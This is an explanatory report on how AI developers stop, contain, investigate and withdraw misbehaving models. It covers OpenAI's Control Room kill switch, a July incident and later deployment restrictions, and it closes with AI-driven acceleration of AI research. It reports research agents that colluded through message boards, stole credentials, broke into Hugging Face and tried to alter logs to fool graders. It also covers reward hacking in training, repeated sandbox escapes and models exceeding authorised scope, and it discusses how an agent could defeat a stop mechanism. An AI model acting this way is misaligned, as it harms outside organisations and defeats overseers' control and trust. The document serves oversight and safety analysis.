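This design addresses the September failure because it doesn't depend on the job shutting itself down when ordered. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that research code is a poor place for a critical safeguard because it is spread across many teams and changes often. All jobs get their output through a much smaller number of inference engines, so OpenAI can enforce the check there.

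If the service goes down, the inference engines refuse every request. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the company also built the system to keep working when other systems fail. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that the engines refuse requests if someone disables or tampers with the service. It also says the system covers all of OpenAI's frontier-model research jobs and that the company is extending it to other research.

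Denial by default means that a fault in Control Room can halt research across the company. Staff with urgent work may then want a way to bypass Control Room. The developer should refuse to build one, or at least require the same approval for using it as for restarting a stopped run.

OpenAI says that a job loses access to model output within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving a stop order. The delay occurs because the system temporarily stores, or caches, the results of permission checks instead of repeating every check. An engine can therefore briefly act on a permission that Control Room has withdrawn. If 1,000 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they could take 3,500 more actions in 35 seconds, compared with 900,000 in two and a half hours.

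OpenAI is trying to reduce the 35-second delay to zero, but most of the time passes before it begins. If a monitor takes 15 minutes to raise an alert and staff use their full half hour to decide, the delay is only about 1% of the total. Letting monitors stop some jobs immediately would save far more time than removing the cache, but it would also interrupt more jobs needlessly.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's ordinary code may keep running after the model has stopped. Control Room also can't undo what an agent has already done. In July, agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Cutting off the model would have stopped it from writing new commands, but the program would have stayed until someone removed it, and the stolen credentials would have worked until someone replaced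 them.

Control Room also works only if agents cannot interfere with it. An agent that used another approved job's identity might keep running after a stop order. This is a realistic concern because the July agents shared credentials with one another and obtained some belonging to OpenAI's security tools. OpenAI therefore needs to test Control Room against both ordinary faults and models that are trying to defeat it.

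The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own claim, and the company has published no independent test results for Control Room. Outsiders have not yet seen the system work in an emergency. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs, or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

### Containing the damage

When developers stop a model's output, the accounts it created, the data it copied and the access it gave to others remain. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started, disabled 311 package repositories the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also cut back the research systems' network access and began rebuilding the compromised machines.

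Finding every copy of the model took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that all jobs using that family of research models were shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. It then discovered another version from the same family and shut it down on July 29. A developer can't contain a copy it has lost track of, so it needs an up-to-date list of all versions, including experimental ones that few people use.

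Security staff need the authority to disconnect machines and revoke credentials without asking the researchers whose work will stop. They also need to contact affected organisations before they are certain what happened. Only Hugging Face could search its own systems and replace its credentials, and its evidence allowed OpenAI to connect the two investigations. Waiting to finish an internal inquiry would have delayed this work.

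The authority to stop a test has to extend to contractors. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that a model Meta was developing hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company working with Meta set up the test wrongly and let the model reach the internet. A developer should agree with such a company beforehand on who watches the model and who can shut it off, and should do its own check of the internet connection.

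### Finding the cause

Investigators need a record that the agent can't change. The July models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and logs so that an automatic grader would not detect their cheating. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs that ultimately reached its graders and monitors. Responders also have to save evidence before they clean up. OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials because it had preserved the files on the agents' outside account.

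OpenAI concludes that impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents together led to the breach. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the answer and earned the reward, which made it more likely to look for such flaws again. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main research model and found that this kind of probing became more common during training.

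OpenAI also worked with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Removing answers from the internet would help against agents looking for answers, but agents trying to understand the scorer would still have the same reason to break out. The agents could well have had both aims, but a developer that accepted only OpenAI's explanation might fix too little.

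An investigation should also look for earlier cases that nobody noticed. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had breached three real organisations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the cases dated back to April and involved misconfigured tests of Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30.

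A small sample would probably have missed these cases. If each breach came from a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the three. Reviewing every stored run is expensive, but AI models can do most of the reading. The review also shows that another developer besides OpenAI had let a test reach real targets without noticing.

### Repairing the system and the model

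OpenAI's July 7 restart was a mistake because staff had fixed the known vulnerabilities without changing the agents' behaviour. Agents were back online within about a day. A lasting fix must cover the environment, the model and the people responding, since any one of them can fail.

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment. It now requires risky jobs to run inside virtual machines, which separate them from the underlying computer, with two independent layers of network controls around them. It is also training models to stay within their authority and to treat messages from unverified agents with suspicion. It has set thresholds for when misbehaviour during training calls for immediate containment and when a repair can wait until the next run.

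Another possible fix is to reward agents for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. This would reduce the pressure to find a forbidden way around it. However, agents might then give up on tasks that are only difficult, so the developer would need to know which tasks have no solution. ExploitGym shows how hard that is to know, because a task that no model has solved may still be possible.

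### What carries over to public use

OpenAI was testing the July models internally. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, and it never meant to release the main research model. OpenAI argues that its public safeguards would have flagged the activity. In its preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software of its public coding product made attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. A separate reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

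This is good evidence that the break-in isn't typical of ordinary use, although even rare attacks add up across millions of tasks. Most customers set easier tasks than ExploitGym's, which should make attacks rarer still, but they also set tasks with missing files and broken tools, the conditions in which the July agents began looking for other ways to finish. OpenAI recommends the reviewing model to its customers but can't be sure that all of them use it.

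Stopping the model is technically easier in some public products. Raj reports that OpenAI's public service already runs on more centralised equipment and has its own systems for taking a model offline. But stopping a public service affects many people who have done nothing wrong, so staff need a way to stop a single task or account. Containment can be harder, because an agent may be working on a customer's computers, which OpenAI can't disconnect. Customers who give agents powerful permissions need their own way to stop them, and someone who knows when to use it.

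### When to resume

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused more than the tests that had gone wrong. OpenAI had halted some internal work on a new model by August 10, according to the article republished by Lieu's office. *Path to Astra* reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After the September 20 escape, OpenAI paused again, stopping reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment.

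A pause is useful only if the developer changes something before it ends. Before restarting the model, the developer should be able to explain why it broke its limits, recreate the conditions to show that the repair works, and show that staff can notice and stop a repeat. The person who approves the restart should not be responsible for meeting the run's deadline. After July, OpenAI approved each kind of job separately, which is safer than restarting everything at once because a mistake affects less of the company's work.

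Another OpenAI case shows that resuming use of a paused model can be reasonable. After a model that had disproved a famous mathematical conjecture repeatedly escaped its sandbox, the company paused it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* reports that OpenAI fixed the problem and turned the model back on. Keeping every model with a known fault switched off would waste useful systems, including ones whose faults the developer has learned to control. But OpenAI itself judged whether its repair was good enough.

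A repaired sandbox can pass thousands of tests and still allow many escapes during a long training run. Suppose 3,000 independent attempts to escape it all fail. The developer can then be about 95% confident that an attempt has less than a 0.1% chance of success (3 divided by 3,000). But in a training run with a million similar attempts, a success rate just under 0.1% would lead to almost 1,000 escapes. The developer therefore needs working monitors and a reliable way to stop the system even after the sandbox passes every test.

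OpenAI uses the number of misalignment flags during a training run to help decide whether to continue, change or pause it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that blocking dangerous actions makes it harder to learn what the model would have done. The company also uses auditing agents that keep changing a task to provoke misbehaviour and can then test whether the safeguards catch it. Results from these varied tests are better evidence for restarting a system than repeating the failed test, which the model may have learned to pass.

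Some of OpenAI's conditions are specific enough for an outsider to check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training should have no live internet access, and that teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out. An outside assessor could look for a connection, attempt an escape, and time how long Control Room takes to stop a run. Other conditions depend on judgement, such as the requirement that the combined protections be "sufficient" for a model's abilities and access. After the September pause, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, a condition that nobody outside the company can check.

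The developer can make such a condition easier to check by stating in advance what evidence would satisfy it. For example, it could promise to restart only after outside testers have failed to escape in a set number of attempts and staff have stopped every run within five minutes in a series of surprise drills. It would have to publish the results even if it failed. A poorly chosen test could still give false assurance, but the developer couldn't quietly lower the standard when a delay became expensive.

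Outsiders also need access to the records. OpenAI declined to give Congress its logs of the Hugging Face intrusion, a refusal that Representative Greg Casar called deeply concerning, according to The Next Web. Publishing the full logs could expose credentials or help attackers, but a trusted assessor could read them privately. OpenAI's work with METR and Redwood shows that it can allow outside review without publishing everything. It could give an assessor the same kind of access to check its conditions before a restart, while a bad result could still change the decision.

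## When should a system be restricted, withdrawn or held back?

Stopping an internal research job mostly delays the developer's own staff. Restricting a public system also interrupts customers' work, so the developer needs milder measures than switching it off. A deployment correction is any restriction a developer puts on a model after release, from limits on individual users to full shutdown.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sorted these restrictions into five kinds and borrowed much of their procedure from how security teams respond to computer break-ins. Their framework covers only models the developer controls access to, because nobody can enforce most of these restrictions on published weights.

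### Five kinds of restriction

O'Brien and colleagues give few figures for speed, so the times below are rough estimates based on what each measure involves.

| Restriction | What it targets | How fast it can act |
|---|---|---|
| By user | Known attackers, or everyone outside an approved list | Minutes, if the developer can identify the users |
| By frequency | Harm that depends on volume, such as mass scanning for flaws | Minutes |
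| By capability or feature | One dangerous kind of output or ability | Seconds for a filter already in place, weeks or more for retraining |
| By use case | Settings where an error is especially costly | Minutes for tools the developer can switch off, longer for rules that customers must follow |
| Shutdown | A danger that nobody can isolate or explain | Minutes to a day, plus the time customers need to switch |

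A developer that knows who the attackers are can block them without affecting honest customers. If it doesn't know, it can limit access to customers on an approved list, provided it drew up the list beforehand.

Developers can undo a change that made misuse easier by limiting how often customers can use the system. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of prompts its customers can send per hour. Users can then run agents for much longer, and some use them to destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services and energy companies. It lifts the limit months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other controls.

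Developers can easily apply some limits on capabilities and features, such as reducing how much text the model considers at once, stopping customers from fine-tuning it, or forbidding it to set its own sub-goals. Removing a dangerous ability is slower and less certain, because training on human feedback makes a model less likely to use an ability but doesn't remove it. Use-case limits, such as a rule against putting the model in self-driving cars, work only if the developer knows what its customers are building.

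Shutdown also comes in degrees. The developer can take the model off the market, cut the power to the machines that run it, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent reviewer approves. Destroying the model is rarely a good first step, since investigators may need it to recreate the failure.

The developer should generally choose the narrowest restriction that covers the whole danger, but that may be a full shutdown. In another scenario, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters on a second company's model, which then gives out a process for developing airborne rabies. The second company considers keeping its trusted customers connected but decides to cut off everyone, because the leaked model could help attackers break into the trusted accounts.

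### What to prepare

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to write down what evidence would trigger each restriction and who can order it. Software should act by itself where a person would be too slow, for example by blocking the design of a pathogen before it reaches the user. People also need to be able to act when no automatic trigger has gone off. One model for this is Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the line can pull to halt production.

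Even a carefully chosen trigger can go off late. In a third scenario, a model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power for itself, and about 15% of its responses have nothing to do with the question. Only a tenth of these reach a person who could mark them as unsatisfactory, because software handles the rest. If the company counts complaints as a share of all responses, they can reach only 1.5%, and its automatic limit of 3% takes effect only when about 30% of responses have gone wrong.

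Customers need a fallback while the system is unavailable, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. An earlier model is usually the most convenient, but it may share the fault. In the third scenario, the company refuses to bring back older models until it has checked them for the same behaviour.

Much of the remaining preparation belongs in the developer's contracts, which should permit it to restrict the model and should require customers in critical fields to maintain backups. The contracts should also exempt safety withdrawals from any promise of availability, because such a promise would otherwise pressure the developer to restore a dangerous model. The developer should settle in advance who gets refunds or credits.

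O'Brien and colleagues would notify customers in tiers, starting with those whose services could hurt someone if they failed, such as makers of mental-health apps. Other businesses would come next, and an email and a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers. The developer needs a current record of which customers run safety-critical services, because it won't have time to find out during an emergency.

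### Comparing the costs

A simple calculation can help when the possible loss is large but bearable. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a flaw has a 2% chance of causing a $5 billion loss before the developer repairs it. The expected loss is $100 million. The developer has two options:

- **Shutdown** averts half the expected loss, because some users move to riskier systems, and costs $30 million. The net gain is 50 − 30 = $20 million.
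- **A partial restriction** averts 40% of the expected loss and costs $5 million. The net gain is 40 − 5 = $35 million.

The partial restriction is better here, but that depends on the probability of the $5 billion loss. Shutdown costs an extra $25 million and averts an extra 10% of the expected loss, so it becomes the better option once the expected loss exceeds $250 million, which happens when the probability is above 5%. Few developers could tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance in the first hours of an incident.

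The assumption about where users go matters even more. If nobody moved to a riskier system, shutdown would avert the whole expected loss and have a net gain of $70 million, twice that of the partial restriction. A developer that claims its customers would move to a riskier system should therefore have evidence, such as what customers did during earlier outages.

A company that counts only its own losses may also decide differently from one that counts everybody's. Suppose it would have to pay for a fifth of the damage but bear the full cost of any restriction. Its expected loss is $20 million, so shutdown would save it $10 million and cost it $30 million. Even if shutdown were the best choice for society, the company would lose money by choosing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest correcting this with financial incentives, including a mutual insurance fund like those in shipping, which could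 cover part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model.

Expected-value calculations fail when the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible. They are useful to someone who makes many similar decisions and can absorb the bad results, because gains and losses then roughly average out. A bad result that ends the series prevents this. If each of twenty independent decisions carries a 2% chance of such a result, the chance of at least one is about 33%.

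Estimates of expected loss are much less reliable for catastrophes than for smaller harms, because developers have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability, and people don't agree on a price for a million deaths. If the true chance is one in 1,000 and the developer believes it is one in 10,000, its estimate of the expected loss is ten times too low. Shutting down needlessly is also much easier to correct than waiting too long, because the developer can restart the system next week but may be unable to undo the harm caused by a delay.

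For harm of this kind, the developer should set a maximum acceptable risk in advance, and if it can't show that the risk is lower, it should restrict the system. This rule won't always favour shutdown, because switching off a system that hospitals or network defenders rely on could cause deaths, and the developer has to count that risk too.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It had released the update on April 24 and 25, and users noticed that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had begun to reward the model partly for users' thumbs-up ratings, which weakened the training that limited flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

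By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's staff had concluded that the model was behaving badly. They changed its standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version on Monday. This took about 24 hours, even though the previous version was ready to use. A developer facing an urgent danger therefore needs a faster measure to apply first.

OpenAI made this decision itself, and it caused little disruption. Customers still had ChatGPT, and few could have come to depend on a three-day-old update. Earlier withdrawals were similarly easy. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days, before many products had been built on either.

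### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 10, 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had called for binding rules under which a release that failed high safety standards would be "blocked or reversed". Two days later, the US government issued an export control directive against two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

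The directive suspended access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's announcement, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that Anthropic took both models offline to comply. Other Claude models stayed available.

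The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled the models for all customers instead of trying to separate them by nationality. The government had ordered access restricted only for certain users. A developer can apply a narrow restriction only if it has the information to sort its users, and few developers would have had everyone's nationality on file. Even a list of account holders wouldn't show who used the model through another company's software.

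According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a possible jailbreak of the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with cybersecurity tasks, including finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Critics of the directive said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to repair insecure code, a task other available models could also do. If they were right, the suspension did little to hinder attackers and took a useful tool away from defenders.

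The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Customers began to regain access on July 1, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The suspension had lasted about 18 days.

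The National Law Review calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The government showed that it could force a model out of service within hours, even when the developer disagreed. But export controls are a clumsy way to fix a jailbreak, because they restrict access by nationality and a flaw in the safeguards is equally useful to an American attacker.

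### Two decisions to hold models back

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests and that OpenAI had planned to release it publicly in October.

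No customer lost a service, since the public had never had GPT-6.1 Astra and could keep using its predecessor. OpenAI gave up some revenue and some of its lead, but only for a short time, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Acting on bad test results usually disrupts customers and sets the company back least when it happens before release, but that is also when outsiders are least likely to discover that a company ignored the results.

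Anthropic adopted a broader restriction. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the pause to safeguards too weak to prevent potential misuse. Anthropic announced at the same time that it was postponing its next training run.

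The hold doesn't withdraw anything customers already use. Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Amodei said setbacks in launching models, both internally and commercially, had caused "costly delays". A hold on general release alone does little to reduce the risks of internal use.

TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes how Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, held back the first Claude in 2022 for more safety testing, about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and it didn't prevent the race he had hoped to avoid. He later said he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

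Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a training delay in 2026, only 11 days after it went public, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. We can't tell from one day's trading how much the delay affected the price and how much other news did, but the rise weakens the excuse that shareholders would never tolerate a delay.

A company can end a voluntary hold whenever it likes. After the summer's pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions. A developer could partly meet this demand by publishing conditions for ending the hold that outsiders can check, as it would for a restart.

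### People and services that depend on a model

OpenAI's later withdrawal of GPT-4o showed how attached people can become to a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who thought of the model as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired it again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had several hundred million users, so that was still several hundred thousand people.

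The warm, agreeable manner that makes people fond of a model can overlap with the flattery that led OpenAI to reverse its April update. Users' protests against losing a model are therefore weak evidence that it is safe, though they do suggest strongly that withdrawing it suddenly will hurt people. If the danger isn't urgent, the developer should announce a withdrawal date, let users save their conversations and offer the replacement alongside the old model for a while. In an emergency the developer can't give notice, but it can explain the decision afterwards and say whether the model is coming back.

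Critical services need a working replacement more than they need advance notice. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent cases can't wait 18 days for a government review. During the Fable 5 suspension, The National Law Review advised companies to look for every tool that called the suspended models, including tools that did so under other names or through automatic routing. A company whose software automatically switches to the newest model may depend on that model without anyone having decided to use it.

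When a widely used model shuts down, many customers will look for a replacement at the same time. Suppose one model handles 40% of all requests and three rivals handle 20% each. If the first shuts down and its users spread evenly among the others, each rival gets two-thirds more traffic. Some of them may slow down or fail. A backup that worked when one hospital tested it could therefore be unavailable when every hospital needs it. Customers that provide critical services should reserve capacity elsewhere or keep enough trained staff to work without AI.

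Developers can test these arrangements by moving willing customers to their backups for an hour and seeing what breaks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that contracts alone can't guarantee that the backups work, because customers may neglect them or build poor ones. They think it may be wiser in some areas, such as nuclear launch decisions, to limit the use of AI from the start than to rely on a backup.

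### Would a company withdraw a misaligned model?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in 2024 that a company might keep a very capable and extremely valuable model in service even after catching it trying to escape. Others at the company could dismiss the attempt as a fluke, or as the model imitating something in its training data, and argue that competitors would overtake any company that stopped. Safety researchers who found the evidence convincing might therefore fail to persuade the people who would have to give up the model.

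Companies withdrew or held back models in all four cases, three times without a government order, which rules out the simplest version of this claim. But none of the cases matches his scenario. GPT-4o's fault was flattery, and OpenAI had an older version ready. The Fable 5 suspension and Anthropic's hold were both about misuse. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, because OpenAI was responding to unauthorised behaviour by the model itself, but nobody outside the company depended on it yet.

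Shlegeris's argument fits the Hugging Face break-in better. OpenAI locked away the unreleased research model that did most of the damage, but kept GPT-5.6 Sol in service even though it had also taken part. Anthropic kept updating Mythos after disclosing the breaches by Mythos 5, and after repairs OpenAI turned back on the mathematical model that had escaped its sandbox.

These decisions may have been correct, since the break-ins happened during hacking tests, not ordinary use. Still, the companies responded to strong evidence of misaligned actions mainly by changing the tests, the monitoring and the training. A company in Shlegeris's scenario would probably try the same things first, but a model that was capable enough might learn to behave well only until it had another chance to escape.

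The evidence also has to reach people who can act on it, including customers, who can't ask why a model is still running after an incident they don't know about. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May 2026, and KTVU reports that Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects Anthropic to recognise that point and then stop. The company could answer part of this objection by naming the evidence that would lead it to withdraw a model, such as a second deliberate escape attempt after a repair. It should name this evidence before it depends on the model, and it should regularly practise doing its own research without the model,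 because otherwise it may be the only customer with no fallback.

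## Should the system be used to build its successor?

Anthropic would find it particularly hard to do research without its models, because they write most of its code. The Decoder reports that in mid-2026 the company's leaders put the share at more than 90%, counting scripts and experimental code. Some of this code is used to develop newer versions of Claude, so the company already uses each model to help build the next.

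Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is when AI systems build more capable successors, which then build their own. People still direct this work. Amodei said on November 30, 2026, that no model could yet build the next one by itself, but that this might soon change, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

### Why it is a separate decision

A developer can let its staff use a model for ordinary software and still keep it away from the next model's training. A bug in the training process can affect every later model without anyone outside the company seeing it happen, while a bug in payroll software affects only payroll, and someone will probably complain about it.

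Suppose a model grades the programs its successor writes during training, and wrongly accepts 1% of those that cheat on their tests. If the successor writes a million cheating programs, it is rewarded 10,000 times for cheating. It may then cheat more often, and if it later grades the next model's work, it may accept an even larger share of cheating programs. A misaligned model could also accept them deliberately. The developer should therefore record which model wrote each batch of training data and which model gave each grade, so that if one of those models turns out to have a fault, the developer knows which successors to check or retrain.

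Safety research can benefit from the same help. A model that runs experiments quickly can look for cheaper training methods or for signs of deception, and the developer decides how much time it spends on each. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains how speed becomes a danger. A model that does much of the coding helps developers finish its successor sooner, the successor does even more of the work, and each round leaves less time to check the new model before it starts on the next.

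### How much of the research AI does

Code volume is the easiest measure of productivity to count and probably the least informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but the company concedes this almost certainly overstates the gain.

Developers also ask their staff how much AI increases their productivity. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People are poor judges of their own productivity gains. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported that AI tools made them three times as fast, but METR's own staff, who know of past gaps between perceived and actual gains, reported the smallest change in the value of their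 work. In a separate review in May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

Even an accurate personal estimate of the speedup would overstate the effect on the company. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a research project and a model makes it 12 times as fast. Researchers still have to choose the experiments and wait for them to run, so the project takes 0.6 + 0.4/12 ≈ 0.63 of its former time, which makes it only about 1.6 times as fast.

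Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, tries to measure Claude's overall role in the company's AI research and development. It found that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. But that work may account for much less than 26% of the progress, because Claude could be leading many small jobs while people lead the few that matter most. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates the index to forecast that Claude will lead most of the research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. This forecast is weakly supported because it relies on only six months of ratings.

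OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention, so the system is closer to a capable assistant than to an independent researcher. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

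### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR's researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

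Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

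METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, and AI raises that to about 2 times. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the study and isn't confident in the conclusion.

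The result also depends heavily on the method. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The benchmark tasks are easy to check, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster.

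Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what drove the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a good reason to keep methods secret, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. A doubling is the best available estimate, but a much smaller acceleration is still possible.

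### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

A doubling is also a capability threshold in Anthropic's written safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. By the time it reaches this threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the two conditions:

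- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version said it seemed plausible that the company had exceeded this factor, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI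 development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, in a filing for its stock market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the earlier one is only about that model and the declaration is about where the research is heading.

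Counting expected progress is sensible, because a company that waited to measure a full doubling would detect it late. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, so a developer should have the stronger protections in place well before its best estimate reaches the threshold.

### Safety cases and staged access

OpenAI's Control Room requires a safety case for jobs that run AI agents. For work on a successor, the safety case should show either that the agents couldn't do serious damage if they tried or that staff would catch the damage before it reached the new model.

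For example, suppose agents write 100,000 training examples and about 1%, or 1,000, are faulty. The developer plants 500 faulty examples of its own, and its checks catch 490 of them, or 98%. If the checks do equally well on the real faults, about 20 of the 1,000 will get through. Twenty wrong sums would do little harm, but twenty examples that teach a model to hide its mistakes might do more. The developer therefore has to specify in its case which faults matter, and redo the case when the agents get new tools or a more capable model.

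OpenAI controls both the work and its approval, which makes the safety case a weaker check than it appears. Mowshowitz asks who audits developers' risk reports and who decides whether they are good enough, and the same questions apply to safety cases.

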